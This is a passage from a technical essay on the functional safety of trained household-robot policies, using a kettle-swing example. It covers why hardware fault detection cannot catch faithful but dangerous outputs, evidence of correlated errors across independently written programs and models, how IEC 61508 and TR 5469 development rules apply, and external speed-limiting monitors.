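### What the appliance standards' wording supports

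Calling a dangerous but faithful output a systematic fault fits the appliance standards best, although they have no provisions specific to trained policies. Annex R of IEC 60335-1 has tables for hardware faults and development rules against systematic faults in software, but no category for insufficiencies. The closest entry in the tables is for custom chips whose output departs from their specification, so it doesn't help when no specification covers the movement.

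The standard's wording gives little support to the view that nothing failed. Under its definition, unintended operation can be a dangerous malfunction even if no one broke a written rule. Clause 4 also requires appliances to work in normal use without endangering people. A manufacturer could reply that the swing was the policy's intended operation, but it would be hard to argue that anyone intended the arm to pass so close to a child.

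If a manufacturer successfully classed the policy as functional, Annex R would not apply to it, but the swing would still be systematic in the sense of IEC 61508.

The choice of category affects what a manufacturer does after the near miss. If it treats the swing as systematic, one incident is evidence about every robot of that model, and the remedy is to change the design. If it treats the swing as random, it may only add one to a count. Suppose it allows one dangerous movement per 100,000 encounters with a child, and 100,000 robots each have 200 such encounters a year. The allowance would then permit 200 dangerous movements a year.

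A manufacturer that treated the swing as an insufficiency would search for whatever triggered it, test other backlit scenes, and warn the designers of the rest of the robot about the weakness. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies found in operation to derive new safety requirements. A manufacturer that saw no failure might add a requirement for the next model and leave the existing robots as they are.

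A manufacturer can classify the swing as systematic and still measure how often such outputs occur. Delseny and colleagues show why the rate matters. If a model's uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk, they consider reducing engineering faults through the development standards irrelevant and call for an independent safeguard. If it is far below, they consider the existing standards enough. Classifying the swing as systematic doesn't establish which case applies or how to check the policy. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls the verification of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question.

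## Why fault detection passes a faithful but dangerous output

An appliance manufacturer's existing self-tests can't stop a policy's dangerous output if that output is faithful. Each test compares the machine with its own design, and a faithful output agrees with that design however much harm it does.

P is the policy's program together with its weights, and x is the input that reaches it, which consists of the camera images, the joint angles, the instruction and any random numbers the policy draws. P(x) is the output the program prescribes for x, and y is the output the machine actually sends to the motors.

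1. A fault detector raises an alarm only if y, or the machine's internal state, departs from a reference derived from P or from the hardware design.
2. If an output is faithful, then y = P(x) and the internal state is healthy, so neither departs from such a reference.
3. Therefore the detector raises no alarm for any faithful output.
4. Some faithful outputs are safe and others are dangerous.
5. Therefore the detector responds to a faithful output in the same way whether P(x) is safe or dangerous.

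Lines 3 and 5 follow from the rest. Line 4 is true because a quick arm movement that is harmless in an empty kitchen is dangerous beside a child. Lines 1 and 2 mostly define "fault detector" and "faithful", so anyone who objects has to show that the checks engineers actually use don't fit those definitions.

Real fault detectors also raise false alarms, for instance when an engineer has set the clock tolerance too tight. These alarms don't help catch a dangerous output, because they occur as often when the kitchen is empty as when a child is beside the appliance.

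How much this matters depends on what causes the dangerous commands. Suppose that out of every ten million commands, 100 are faithful but dangerous, and one is dangerous because of a hardware fault. A perfect fault detector would reduce the number of dangerous commands from 101 to 100. In a robot with an excellent policy and poor hardware, the proportions could be reversed, and the same detector would remove nearly all the danger.

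### The kettle swing with every test passing

Suppose the robot's policy runs on two processors in lockstep, so both execute the same instructions on the same inputs while a separate circuit compares their results. The robot also has a checksum for the policy's weights, a second clock to check the first, and a watchdog timer that must receive a signal from the program every 15 to 25 milliseconds.

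The table shows three situations. In an empty kitchen, the policy moves the kettle gently at 0.3 metres a second. When a child runs past, it swings the kettle at 1.5 metres a second. The last column shows a robot with a better policy, which would have moved the kettle gently past the child if its weights had been intact. Radiation has flipped one bit in the robot's memory and changed a weight from 3 to 67, which happens to produce exactly the same swing.

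| Check | Reference | Gentle movement, empty kitchen | Faithful swing past the child | Same swing after a flipped bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | The other processor's result | 0.3 and 0.3 m/s: pass | 1.5 and 1.5 m/s: pass | 1.5 and 1.5 m/s: pass |
| Weight checksum | Remainder stored at the factory | 7C41 and 7C41: pass | 7C41 and 7C41: pass | 7C41 and 19D6: alarm |
| Clock | 2 GHz, within 1% | 1.998 GHz: pass | 1.998 GHz: pass | 1.998 GHz: pass |
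| Watchdog | Signal after 15 to 25 ms | 20 ms: pass | 20 ms: pass | 20 ms: pass |

The results are the same for the gentle movement and the faithful swing because none of the references depends on where the child is. Timing doesn't distinguish them either, since a network of this kind usually does the same number of multiplications for every image.

The checksum detects the flipped bit, but perhaps too late, because checking all the weights takes about 0.7 seconds and the arm travels about a metre in that time. The two processors compute the same swing because they read the same damaged weight from shared memory. If each had its own copy of the weights, one would compute 0.3 and the other 1.5, and the comparison would detect the mismatch before the command reached the motors.

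The faithful swing endangers the child as much as the swing caused by radiation, but the checksum raises an alarm only for the one caused by radiation. It would also raise an alarm if a flipped bit turned a dangerous swing into a gentle one.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of IEC 61508's guide to techniques gives the aim of a comparator as detecting "non-simultaneous" failures in a processor or in the comparator itself. When the policy's weights are at fault, both processors go wrong at the same moment and in the same way.

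### Comparing two different programs

Lockstep compares the outputs of two processors running the same program. If the processors ran different programs, written by separate teams from the same specification, the comparison could also expose a design error.

In the oven example, the first program has the wrong comparison sign, and a second team working from the same specification writes a program with the right one. When the sensors read 300 and 230 °C, the faulty program leaves the relay closed, while the correct one opens it. Both processors are healthy, and each output is faithful to its own program, but comparing the outputs reveals a mismatch, so the control can shut the oven down.

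This is an exception if "fault detection" includes such comparisons. It doesn't contradict line 1, because the second program's output doesn't come from the first program. The comparison adds another team's reading of the specification.

Engineers call the method N-version programming or diverse programming. According to the same guide, a system with a safe state can require all versions to agree, and two versions are typically enough for that. A system without a safe state needs a majority vote or some other way to choose a result. The guide states that the technique doesn't prevent errors in interpreting the specification. It also wouldn't help the oven whose specification gave the limit as 380 °C, because both teams would copy that number.

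The method's value depends on how often programs written by separate teams fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, two good programs will rarely fail together. For years, many of its advocates assumed that the failures were nearly independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, work alone to write the same program. It had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

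The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such inputs, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

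Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the program's comparisons had limited precision, so comparing cosines sometimes gave the wrong answer. More than one student forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. That oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

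About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same parts. They also suggested that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Avižienis, who had helped propose N-version programming and later co-wrote the widely used definitions of fault, error and failure. He and three former students argued that the experiment measured a casual process with classroom programmers. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 82 faults were removed from six programs before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

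About five years after first presenting their experiment, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had never tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had dictated algorithms and even intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ. A later NASA-led study, which used a development method similar to UCLA's, tested 20 programs from four universities and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on that study.

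On independence, then, Knight and Leveson had the better of the argument. But their own figures also show that voting works. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a majority vote among three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, an improvement of about 17 times. If three programs with that average rate had failed independently, the vote would have failed about

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 1.5 times in a million

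which would have been an improvement of nearly 500 times. Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless, only that calculations which assume independence can be far too optimistic.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can prove that a particular pair of programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Aviation practice, for example, allows no more than about 10⁻⁹ critical failures an hour. By the 3/λ formula used earlier for software, showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less often than that would take three billion failure-free hours.

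### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts at the original missile problem. The 48 that passed the 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Even among pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 out of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

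Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without that program, the average would have been about 173. Voting corrects a mistake made by one program but not a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

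These were ordinary programs that an engineer can read, although AI systems wrote them. The results still bear on trained policies, because those systems had learned from overlapping material and their shared errors persisted across companies, models and languages.

### Errors that separately trained networks share

A manufacturer can't give a second team a full specification of how a robot should move, but it can train a second network and compare the two. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* proposes using at least three machine learning components, with different models, training data and development teams, or with different kinds of input. The paper suggests that if the components work independently, engineers might treat simultaneous wrong outputs like three independent hardware faults, which are considered too unlikely to need further measures under the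 car industry's functional safety standard.

Recent measurements give little support for assuming independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which cover how often two language models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

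Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better networks may therefore not make better checks on each other, because the errors that remain as networks improve seem to be common to all of them.

A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

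Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three developers on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a GPT model and Claude models shared some wrong answers and gave them consistently when asked repeatedly, so shared errors are not always hesitant guesses. However, it compared the models on only 46 questions.

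Networks that recognise objects are closer to a robot's task. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several of them on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false sightings. Two networks of different design were both wrong on 9.6% of the items, and at least one was wrong on 27.5%. Their separate error rates therefore add up to about 37%. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on at most about 3.4% of the items, and the observed 9.6% is nearly three times that.

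Using different designs did reduce shared errors. Two versions from the YOLO family of networks shared errors on 15.6% of the items, while the best pair of unrelated designs shared them on 7.1%. When five different networks used images from one camera, all five were wrong on 4.4%. When one network used images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, it was wrong in every view on 9.7%. Nagao and Machida point out that no voting rule can correct an error that all the members share.

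A robot could raise an alarm when its networks disagree instead of taking a vote. All five networks were right on 62.8% of the items and all were wrong on 4.4%, which leaves about 33% where some were right and others wrong. An alarm on every disagreement would expose most of the errors, but it would go off for about a third of everything the robot looked at. A manufacturer would have to tolerate some disagreement, and the more it tolerated, the more errors would go undetected.

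Different kinds of input may be more promising than different networks. A bright window behind a child can cause errors in any network that relies on an ordinary camera, but it need not affect a sensor that measures distance by sound or radar. Even so, two networks trained without recordings of children could both misjudge a child's speed, whichever sensors they use.

### When two policies disagree

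A policy outputs a movement, and often more than one movement is good. Suppose two policies have to carry the kettle around a vase. One steers left at 0.4 metres a second and the other steers right at the same speed. Their commands differ by 0.8 metres a second, although both are safe. Averaging them would cancel the sideways motion and send the arm straight into the vase.

The same problem arises inside a single policy that chooses at random among movements. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that such a policy can produce very different actions for the same observation during a successful run, so the spread of the actions alone is weak evidence of failure. The paper measures whether the actions fall into a few clear groups, such as "left" and "right", or scatter between them.

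Suppose that the manufacturer trains two policies on the same recordings, none of which contains a child. As the child runs past, one policy commands 1.50 metres a second and the other 1.48. The commands nearly match, so a comparison with any reasonable tolerance allows the swing.

Disagreement between separately trained policies can show that the training data didn't determine what to do. The policies tend to act alike where they have many demonstrations to copy, and differently where they have few. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, therefore describe disagreement as an indirect signal of how well the demonstrations cover a situation. They also cite earlier findings that such policies often converge on similar behaviour, so the policies may agree even where there are few demonstrations.

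Developers can use disagreement between policies to decide which demonstrations to collect. In earlier work that Keller and colleagues describe, researchers collected new demonstrations in the situations where two policies disagreed most, and needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than with the other methods they tried. If two policies disagree whenever a child enters the kitchen, the manufacturer has a good reason to record more scenes with children.

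Disagreement is weaker as a safety check. Keller and colleagues stress that a policy may generalise correctly to an unfamiliar situation. They also found that the usual tests on simulated household tasks mainly reward a measure for recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover poorly. The tests are much less informative about whether the measure can pick out dangerous moments within a familiar task, such as a child running past while a robot carries a kettle to the table. To address this, the researchers altered the images, instructions and joint readings within a task. They got comparable or better results from a single policy by measuring how far each situation lay from its training examples. That distance also measures unfamiliarity, so a high score doesn't establish that the movement is dangerous.

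### Range and plausibility checks

The appliance standards also accept plausibility checks, and some of these can stop a faithful output. For example, a rule that the arm must not exceed 0.25 metres a second while a person is within reach would block the swing at 1.5 metres a second, whether the command came from a flipped bit or from the policy working as trained.

Such a rule doesn't refute line 1, because the 0.25 came from someone's decision about how fast a hot kettle may move near a person, not from the policy or the computer. One way to recognise such outside knowledge is to ask whether the reference would have to change if the manufacturer retrained the policy or changed the processor. Retraining the policy would require a new checksum, and a faster processor would require a new clock frequency, but the speed limit near people could stay the same in both cases.

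Range checks fit the argument less well, because some of them take their limits from the policy itself. The circuit that Xie and colleagues tested, for example, used a range recorded during normal operation. That range reflects P's behaviour only on the inputs that the developers recorded. An unusual scene could make a fault-free network produce a value above that range, and the circuit would then interfere with a faithful calculation.

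Strictly, line 2 is true only if the reference allows everything that P could prescribe. A checksum and a lockstep comparison meet this condition, but a recorded range may not. Even so, a value outside the range shows only that something is unusual, as disagreement between policies does, and not that it is dangerous. A dangerous swing made up of ordinary values would pass the range check.

One could also object that line 1 defines fault detection too narrowly, and IEC 61508 supports this objection. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes fault detection as "checking a system for erroneous states". Its entry includes plausibility checks, N-version programming and assertions (conditions that a program tests before and after a calculation). It also includes the "safety bag", a monitor that engineers build to a different specification and run on an independent computer. The monitor ensures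 only that the main computer's actions are safe, not necessarily correct.

However, the same guide separates these methods from the hardware tests. It lists comparators, memory patterns, checksums and watchdogs in an annex on controlling random hardware failures. It lists assertions, diverse programs and the safety bag in an annex on software, as ways to catch design and coding mistakes. It presents the safety bag, and defensive programming in general, as ways to catch mistakes in the specification or requirements too. So the narrow definition matches a division already in the standard, even though the standard uses "fault detection" for methods on both sides.

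Fault detection passes a faithful but dangerous output if its checks use a reference that comes from the program or the hardware design and allows every output the program could prescribe. Adding more such checks doesn't help, because none of them can distinguish a dangerous faithful output from a safe one. The claim no longer holds if "fault detection" includes checks against an independent statement of what is safe, or comparisons with a differently built program. An independent statement can catch the dangerous output only if it covers the danger, and a comparison can catch it only if the other program doesn't share the error.

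A manufacturer could easily install a check of the wider kind that misses the swing. The plausibility check in Table R.1 is a measure against component faults, and the table gives no speed limit for a robot arm. If the manufacturer chose a limit of 2 metres a second to protect the gearbox, the check would reject many erratic commands after a hardware fault but still let the arm swing the kettle past the child's face at 1.5 metres a second.

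## Whether development rules can be applied to a trained policy

If the swing of the kettle is a systematic failure, the standards address it with rules for specifying, building, testing and changing software. A manufacturer can apply most of these rules to the code around a trained policy, and many of them to the process that trains it. Several cannot be applied to the weights themselves, because the weights do not contain what those rules are meant to check.

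The rules in Annex R of the appliance standard come from IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 goes through the techniques in that part table by table and considers how each would apply to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) does the same for the car industry's software rules, concentrating on networks that learn from labelled examples.

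### Specification and architecture

The specification for the oven's cut-out requires the relay to open when the higher reading exceeds 280 °C. This requirement covers every pair of readings, including pairs that no tester will try, whereas a training set covers only the scenes in it. A reviewer could watch 50,000 recordings of people carrying kettles, find every one safe, and still know nothing definite about how the policy will act in a kitchen that was not recorded. Salay and Czarnecki therefore reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. Substituting one for the other also prevents engineers from tracing each piece of behaviour back to a written requirement.

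The manufacturer can still set exact requirements for the system around the policy, such as that no camera image be more than 40 milliseconds old and that the motors stop if no command arrives for 60 milliseconds. It can require a minimum distance between a full kettle and any person, although someone must then decide what the robot has to recognise as a person. (TR 5469 raises the case of a pedestrian in a wheelchair.) It can also specify the data, such as recordings of children of several heights entering by each door, in daylight and under lamps.

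The code surrounding a policy can be divided into modules, as the architecture rule requires. But a policy that turns camera images directly into motor commands is a single network, with no layer designed to detect people. Engineers might find a group of units that responds to people, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* warns that this structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. The paper recommends that the car standard allow machine learning only in individual components. A robot built that way might use one network to locate people and ordinary code to plan the arm's path around them. It would be easier to assess, but it would no longer learn its movements from demonstrations.

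### Module design and coding rules

Rules on module design limit module size because people make fewer mistakes in code they can understand. Lines of code are a poor measure of a network's size, since the same short program can run a million weights or seven billion. TR 5469 suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead. Assessors can count these, but a network small enough to understand would probably be too small to control a robot carrying a kettle around a kitchen.

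Coding rules, such as limits on unconditional jumps and on pointers (stored memory addresses), apply fully to the library that does the multiplications and to the code that loads the weights. A list of weights contains no jumps or pointers, so it satisfies these rules however the arm behaves. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that about 40% of the car standard's 34 techniques for individual software units didn't apply to machine learning. It proposes requiring the purpose of each technique rather than the technique itself. For example, the ban on reusing variable names exists to make code clearer, so a standard could require clarity and let developers choose how to achieve it. This helps with other programming languages, but developers have no generally accepted way to make billions of weights clear.

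Several methods depend on people reading the code. At one weight a second, reading seven billion weights would take about 220 years and reveal very little. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the loss by weighting each of the car standard's methods according to how strongly the standard recommends it:

- With a full specification but a network that nobody can interpret, developers lose about three quarters of the verification methods and almost none of the testing methods.
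- With a network they can interpret but no specification, they lose about half of each.

The kettle policy has neither a full specification nor weights that anyone can read, so at least as many methods would be lost as if it lacked only one of these. But the number of methods lost doesn't measure how many faults would be missed, because one good test may find more faults than ten reviews.

### Tests, validation and changes

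Most testing methods still apply to a trained policy because testers can treat the network as a black box. However, testers often have no expected result to compare with the output. The oven's relay must open when the sensors read 300 and 230 °C, so the tester knows the correct output in advance. When the camera shows a child beside the table, dozens of movements are acceptable, and somebody has to judge the one the policy produced.

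Testers can sometimes avoid that judgement by comparing two outputs. If the arm slows down for a child in front of white curtains, it should also slow down after a program recolours the curtains red. Salay and Czarnecki recommend partial specifications of this kind, and give the example of adding snow to a street scene. But a policy that swings the kettle past the child whatever colour the curtains are would also pass this test.

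For ordinary code, testers also measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. They need one reading above 280 °C and one below it to cover both outcomes of the oven's temperature check. A typical network has almost no such branches, so a single photograph of an empty kitchen can run practically every line of its code. Researchers have proposed instead measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. This measure is stricter, but a set of images could activate every neuron without including a child.

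The car standard also treats every failed software test as serious, because developers can eliminate an error they know about. A trained network, however, usually fails some of its tests. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers analyse the passes as well as the failures. If every test scene with a child also had toys on the floor, a policy that passed may have learned to slow down for toys rather than for the child.

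Validation of the finished product carries over best. A laboratory can send a child-sized dummy across a kitchen without knowing anything about the weights.

Change control is only partly straightforward to apply to a trained policy. The manufacturer can give each file of weights a version number, record the training data and settings behind it, and require approval before release. But the rules also require an analysis of what a change may affect, which is difficult when the change is retraining. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* concludes that developers must revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining. TR 5469 is more lenient and makes full revalidation depend on the impact of the change. To avoid full revalidation, however, the manufacturer must show that the impact is small, which it can hardly do without repeating most of the tests.

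### Three million hours

Since testing survives better than the other rules, a manufacturer might hope to rely on it alone. Suppose it wants to show that a robot makes less than one dangerous movement per million hours. By the formula used earlier for the oven's software, n hours without such a movement give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate, so the test must last

n = 3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3,000,000 hours ≈ 342 robot-years

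This target is not especially strict. At one dangerous movement per million hours, 100,000 robots each working two hours a day would still make about 73 dangerous movements a year.

A manufacturer could collect the hours by running 342 robots day and night for a year, or about 4,100 robots for two hours a day. One dangerous movement during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would need 4.7 million hours. In practice the manufacturer would retrain the policy after such an event, and the count would restart at zero, as it does after any software update. If the manufacturer retrained every month, it would need about 50,000 robots working two hours a day to finish each count before the next update.

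The result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose a child was within reach of the arm for 1% of the three million hours, or 30,000 hours. For that time alone, the bound is 3/30,000, or 100 dangerous movements per million hours. In a home where a toddler is within reach half the time, the data therefore rule out only rates above about 50 per million hours, which is 50 times the target.

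A thousand simulated kitchens, each running at ten times normal speed, would accumulate three million hours in less than two weeks. The bound would then apply to simulated children, so the manufacturer would need separate evidence that real children move and look enough like them.

### How the general standards treat AI

The published edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults but does not recommend it. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* attributes this to the way such a system would reconfigure itself. The entry covers only fault correction, so it doesn't forbid using a policy with fixed weights to carry a kettle. But the paper also argues that current standards don't accept safety requirements that allow a stated probability of failure, and a trained network would usually need such a requirement. According to TR 5469,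 the committee is reviewing the entry on fault correction.

TR 5469 itself offers a way to decide how far existing standards can deal with a piece of AI. It uses three technology classes:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety.
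- Class III covers AI for which no known methods are enough.

Parts of the same product can be in different classes. The library that multiplies the weights can be class I, while a deep network is more likely to be class II or III. The technical report combines the class with a usage level, which describes the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The policy alone keeps the kettle away from people |
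| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no such decisions | A network reports possible brake wear to a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no such decisions | An AI tool helps to write a wear report |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The policy often triggers a separate safety stop |
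| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A network suggests recipes |

At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for every class. At the other levels, class II needs additional requirements, and class III has no known suitable methods, according to the technical report.

One of the technical report's examples is a warehouse robot that estimates distances with a neural network and stops if something is too close. The report puts this network at level A1 and in class II. That seems reasonable, because engineers can measure the true distance to a box and compare it with the network's estimate. It is less clear that a kettle policy belongs in class II, because there is no single correct movement to compare its movement with.

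In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational safety commission KAN objects that the usage levels in a draft of this scheme ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application, and that the class depends only on compliance with standards. A network that controls a feather duster and one that controls a kettle could get the same classification. The classes are also somewhat circular, since a manufacturer can put its policy in class II only after finding methods that make it safe enough, and whether such methods exist is the point in dispute.

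The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the idea under the name "software technology classes". Voting on its general part and its software part closed on 13 November 2026. The 2010 edition is still the published one, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the third edition's expected publication date.

In BSI's copy of the draft scope for part 1, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". The scope mentions class III software only in a note that safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. So a manufacturer could claim an integrity level for the computer but not for the policy. The draft scope of part 3 lists classes II and III without stating what applies to them.

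The new edition adds little of its own about how to develop AI. IEC describes the change in part 1 as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance. The changes to part 3 include requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after modifying the software. These requirements would suit a retrained policy, although IEC doesn't present them as rules for AI.

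Most of the detail will therefore have to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the original proposal, says the specification is needed because existing general standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for part 1, describes requirements for using AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in developing safety functions. Manufacturers are to use part 1 with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026.

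None of this will apply automatically to household appliances, even after publication. The draft of part 3 states that its requirements apply to a product standard only if the responsible committee refers to them or includes them. TC 61 and TC 72 would have to decide whether to do so.

### Can data requirements replace the old rules?

Those who think the rules can be adapted would move much of the work from code to data. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write requirements for the data set, verify that the data meet them, and analyse what is missing. Developers would also check whether the training process gives enough weight to safety. The results would go into a safety case, a documented argument that links each hazard to the evidence that the product controls it.

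TR 5469 describes a similar method. Developers start from the identified hazards and check that the data include every relevant scenario, that the test data include enough reasonable variations of each, and that small changes to a scene don't change the result. Where they can't test every combination of conditions, they can at least test every pair. If a child can enter from four directions, and the child's height, lighting, water level and clutter each have three settings, there are 324 combinations. Fourteen well-chosen scenes can include every pair. But those scenes contain at most 14 of the 27 combinations of height, lighting and water level, so a small child, a bright window and a full kettle may never be tested together.

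Aviation engineers have gone further with simpler networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) divides the inputs into steps, checks small networks on every possible combination, and corrects the remaining errors. Four inputs of 100 steps each would give 100 million cases, which a computer can run quickly. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, which is too many to check. The method also needs a formal statement of the right answer for each input.

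*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies aviation's software objectives, along with those of a planned machine-learning standard called ED-324, to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Because the tool that generates code from a description of the trained network is qualified, the developers can omit some low-level tests. This is good evidence that aviation's existing software rules can ensure that the computer runs the network as designed. For a kettle policy, the same assurance would mean that the output matches what the trained policy computes, but that output could still be dangerous.

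Sceptics think more data can't make up for the missing specification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper argues that no design connects the requirements to the weights, so assessors can't trace one to the other. This point about tracing is sound, although the paper goes too far in treating networks in general as unrepeatable.

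Security certification has the same difficulty. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of how security products fail their evaluations, it is an open question what a requirement for a machine-learning component should state and how an evaluator should check it. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds that existing research explains what to test but provides no checkable chain from a requirement, through a measurement, to a test result. It proposes a format for such a chain, which would help an assessor find a hazard that has no test but wouldn't show that 14 scenes are enough.

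TR 5469 partly supports both sides. It recommends the data methods, but says that a well-designed data set doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk, and that developers can't separately test the data they add for each danger. For a narrow task with measurable right answers, such as estimating a distance, data requirements and a safety case could plausibly support a claim. When a policy is the only thing keeping boiling water away from a child, the same measures can make dangerous movements rarer, but nobody has yet shown that they can establish how rare those movements are.

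A manufacturer can try to avoid that claim by giving the policy a less critical role. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses AI to show operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, while a separate conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. The paper therefore puts its AI at usage level D. The kettle robot might not qualify for level D even with a separate safety stop. A reckless policy would trigger the stop more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. At that level, additional requirements still apply to a class II policy.

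## Protective functions and monitors outside the policy

Nobody can yet establish how rare a policy's dangerous movements are, but a manufacturer can design the robot so that people's safety doesn't depend on their rarity. The manufacturer treats the policy as functional software, gives it no safety credit, and assumes in the safety argument that it may send any command at any moment. A separate protective function between the policy and the motors must then keep dangerous commands from taking effect. The oven already works this way, since its 280 °C code can override the thermostat code.

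*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* describes such a monitor as one of the most popular safety measures. The monitor checks the learned component's output or the feedback from the motors, and when it detects danger it stops the component or substitutes a safe value. If the monitor and the learned component are independent enough, the learned component counts as non-safety-related. The monitor, a much smaller program, must then meet the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. TR 5469 also lists a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits.

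### How a speed limit stops the swing

The protective function in the kettle robot could be a limiter, a short program on its own microcontroller that every motor command has to pass through. The limiter first calculates how fast a command would move the kettle. If a single joint turns at 2.5 radians a second and the kettle is 0.6 metres from that joint, the speed is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 metres a second. With several joints the calculation is longer but still ordinary geometry.

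If the speed v is above the limit L, the limiter multiplies all the joint speeds by L/v. With a limit of 0.25 metres a second, the swing becomes six times slower and keeps its direction. Whatever the policy commands, the limited speed is

v × min(1, L/v) ≤ L

An engineer can check a limiter on the arm's speed on paper and then test it just above and below the limit. The limiter's inputs are a few numbers instead of camera images, and the results of the check hold for any set of policy weights. The limiter also has to measure the arm's actual speed, because a faulty joint controller can move the arm faster than commanded.

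A permanent limit of 0.25 metres a second wouldn't require the robot to detect people, but it would make every task slow. To allow faster movement in an empty room, the limiter needs the distance to the nearest person. The smallest distance at which the kettle may move at speed v is

d = c(t + v/b) + vt + v²/(2b) + g

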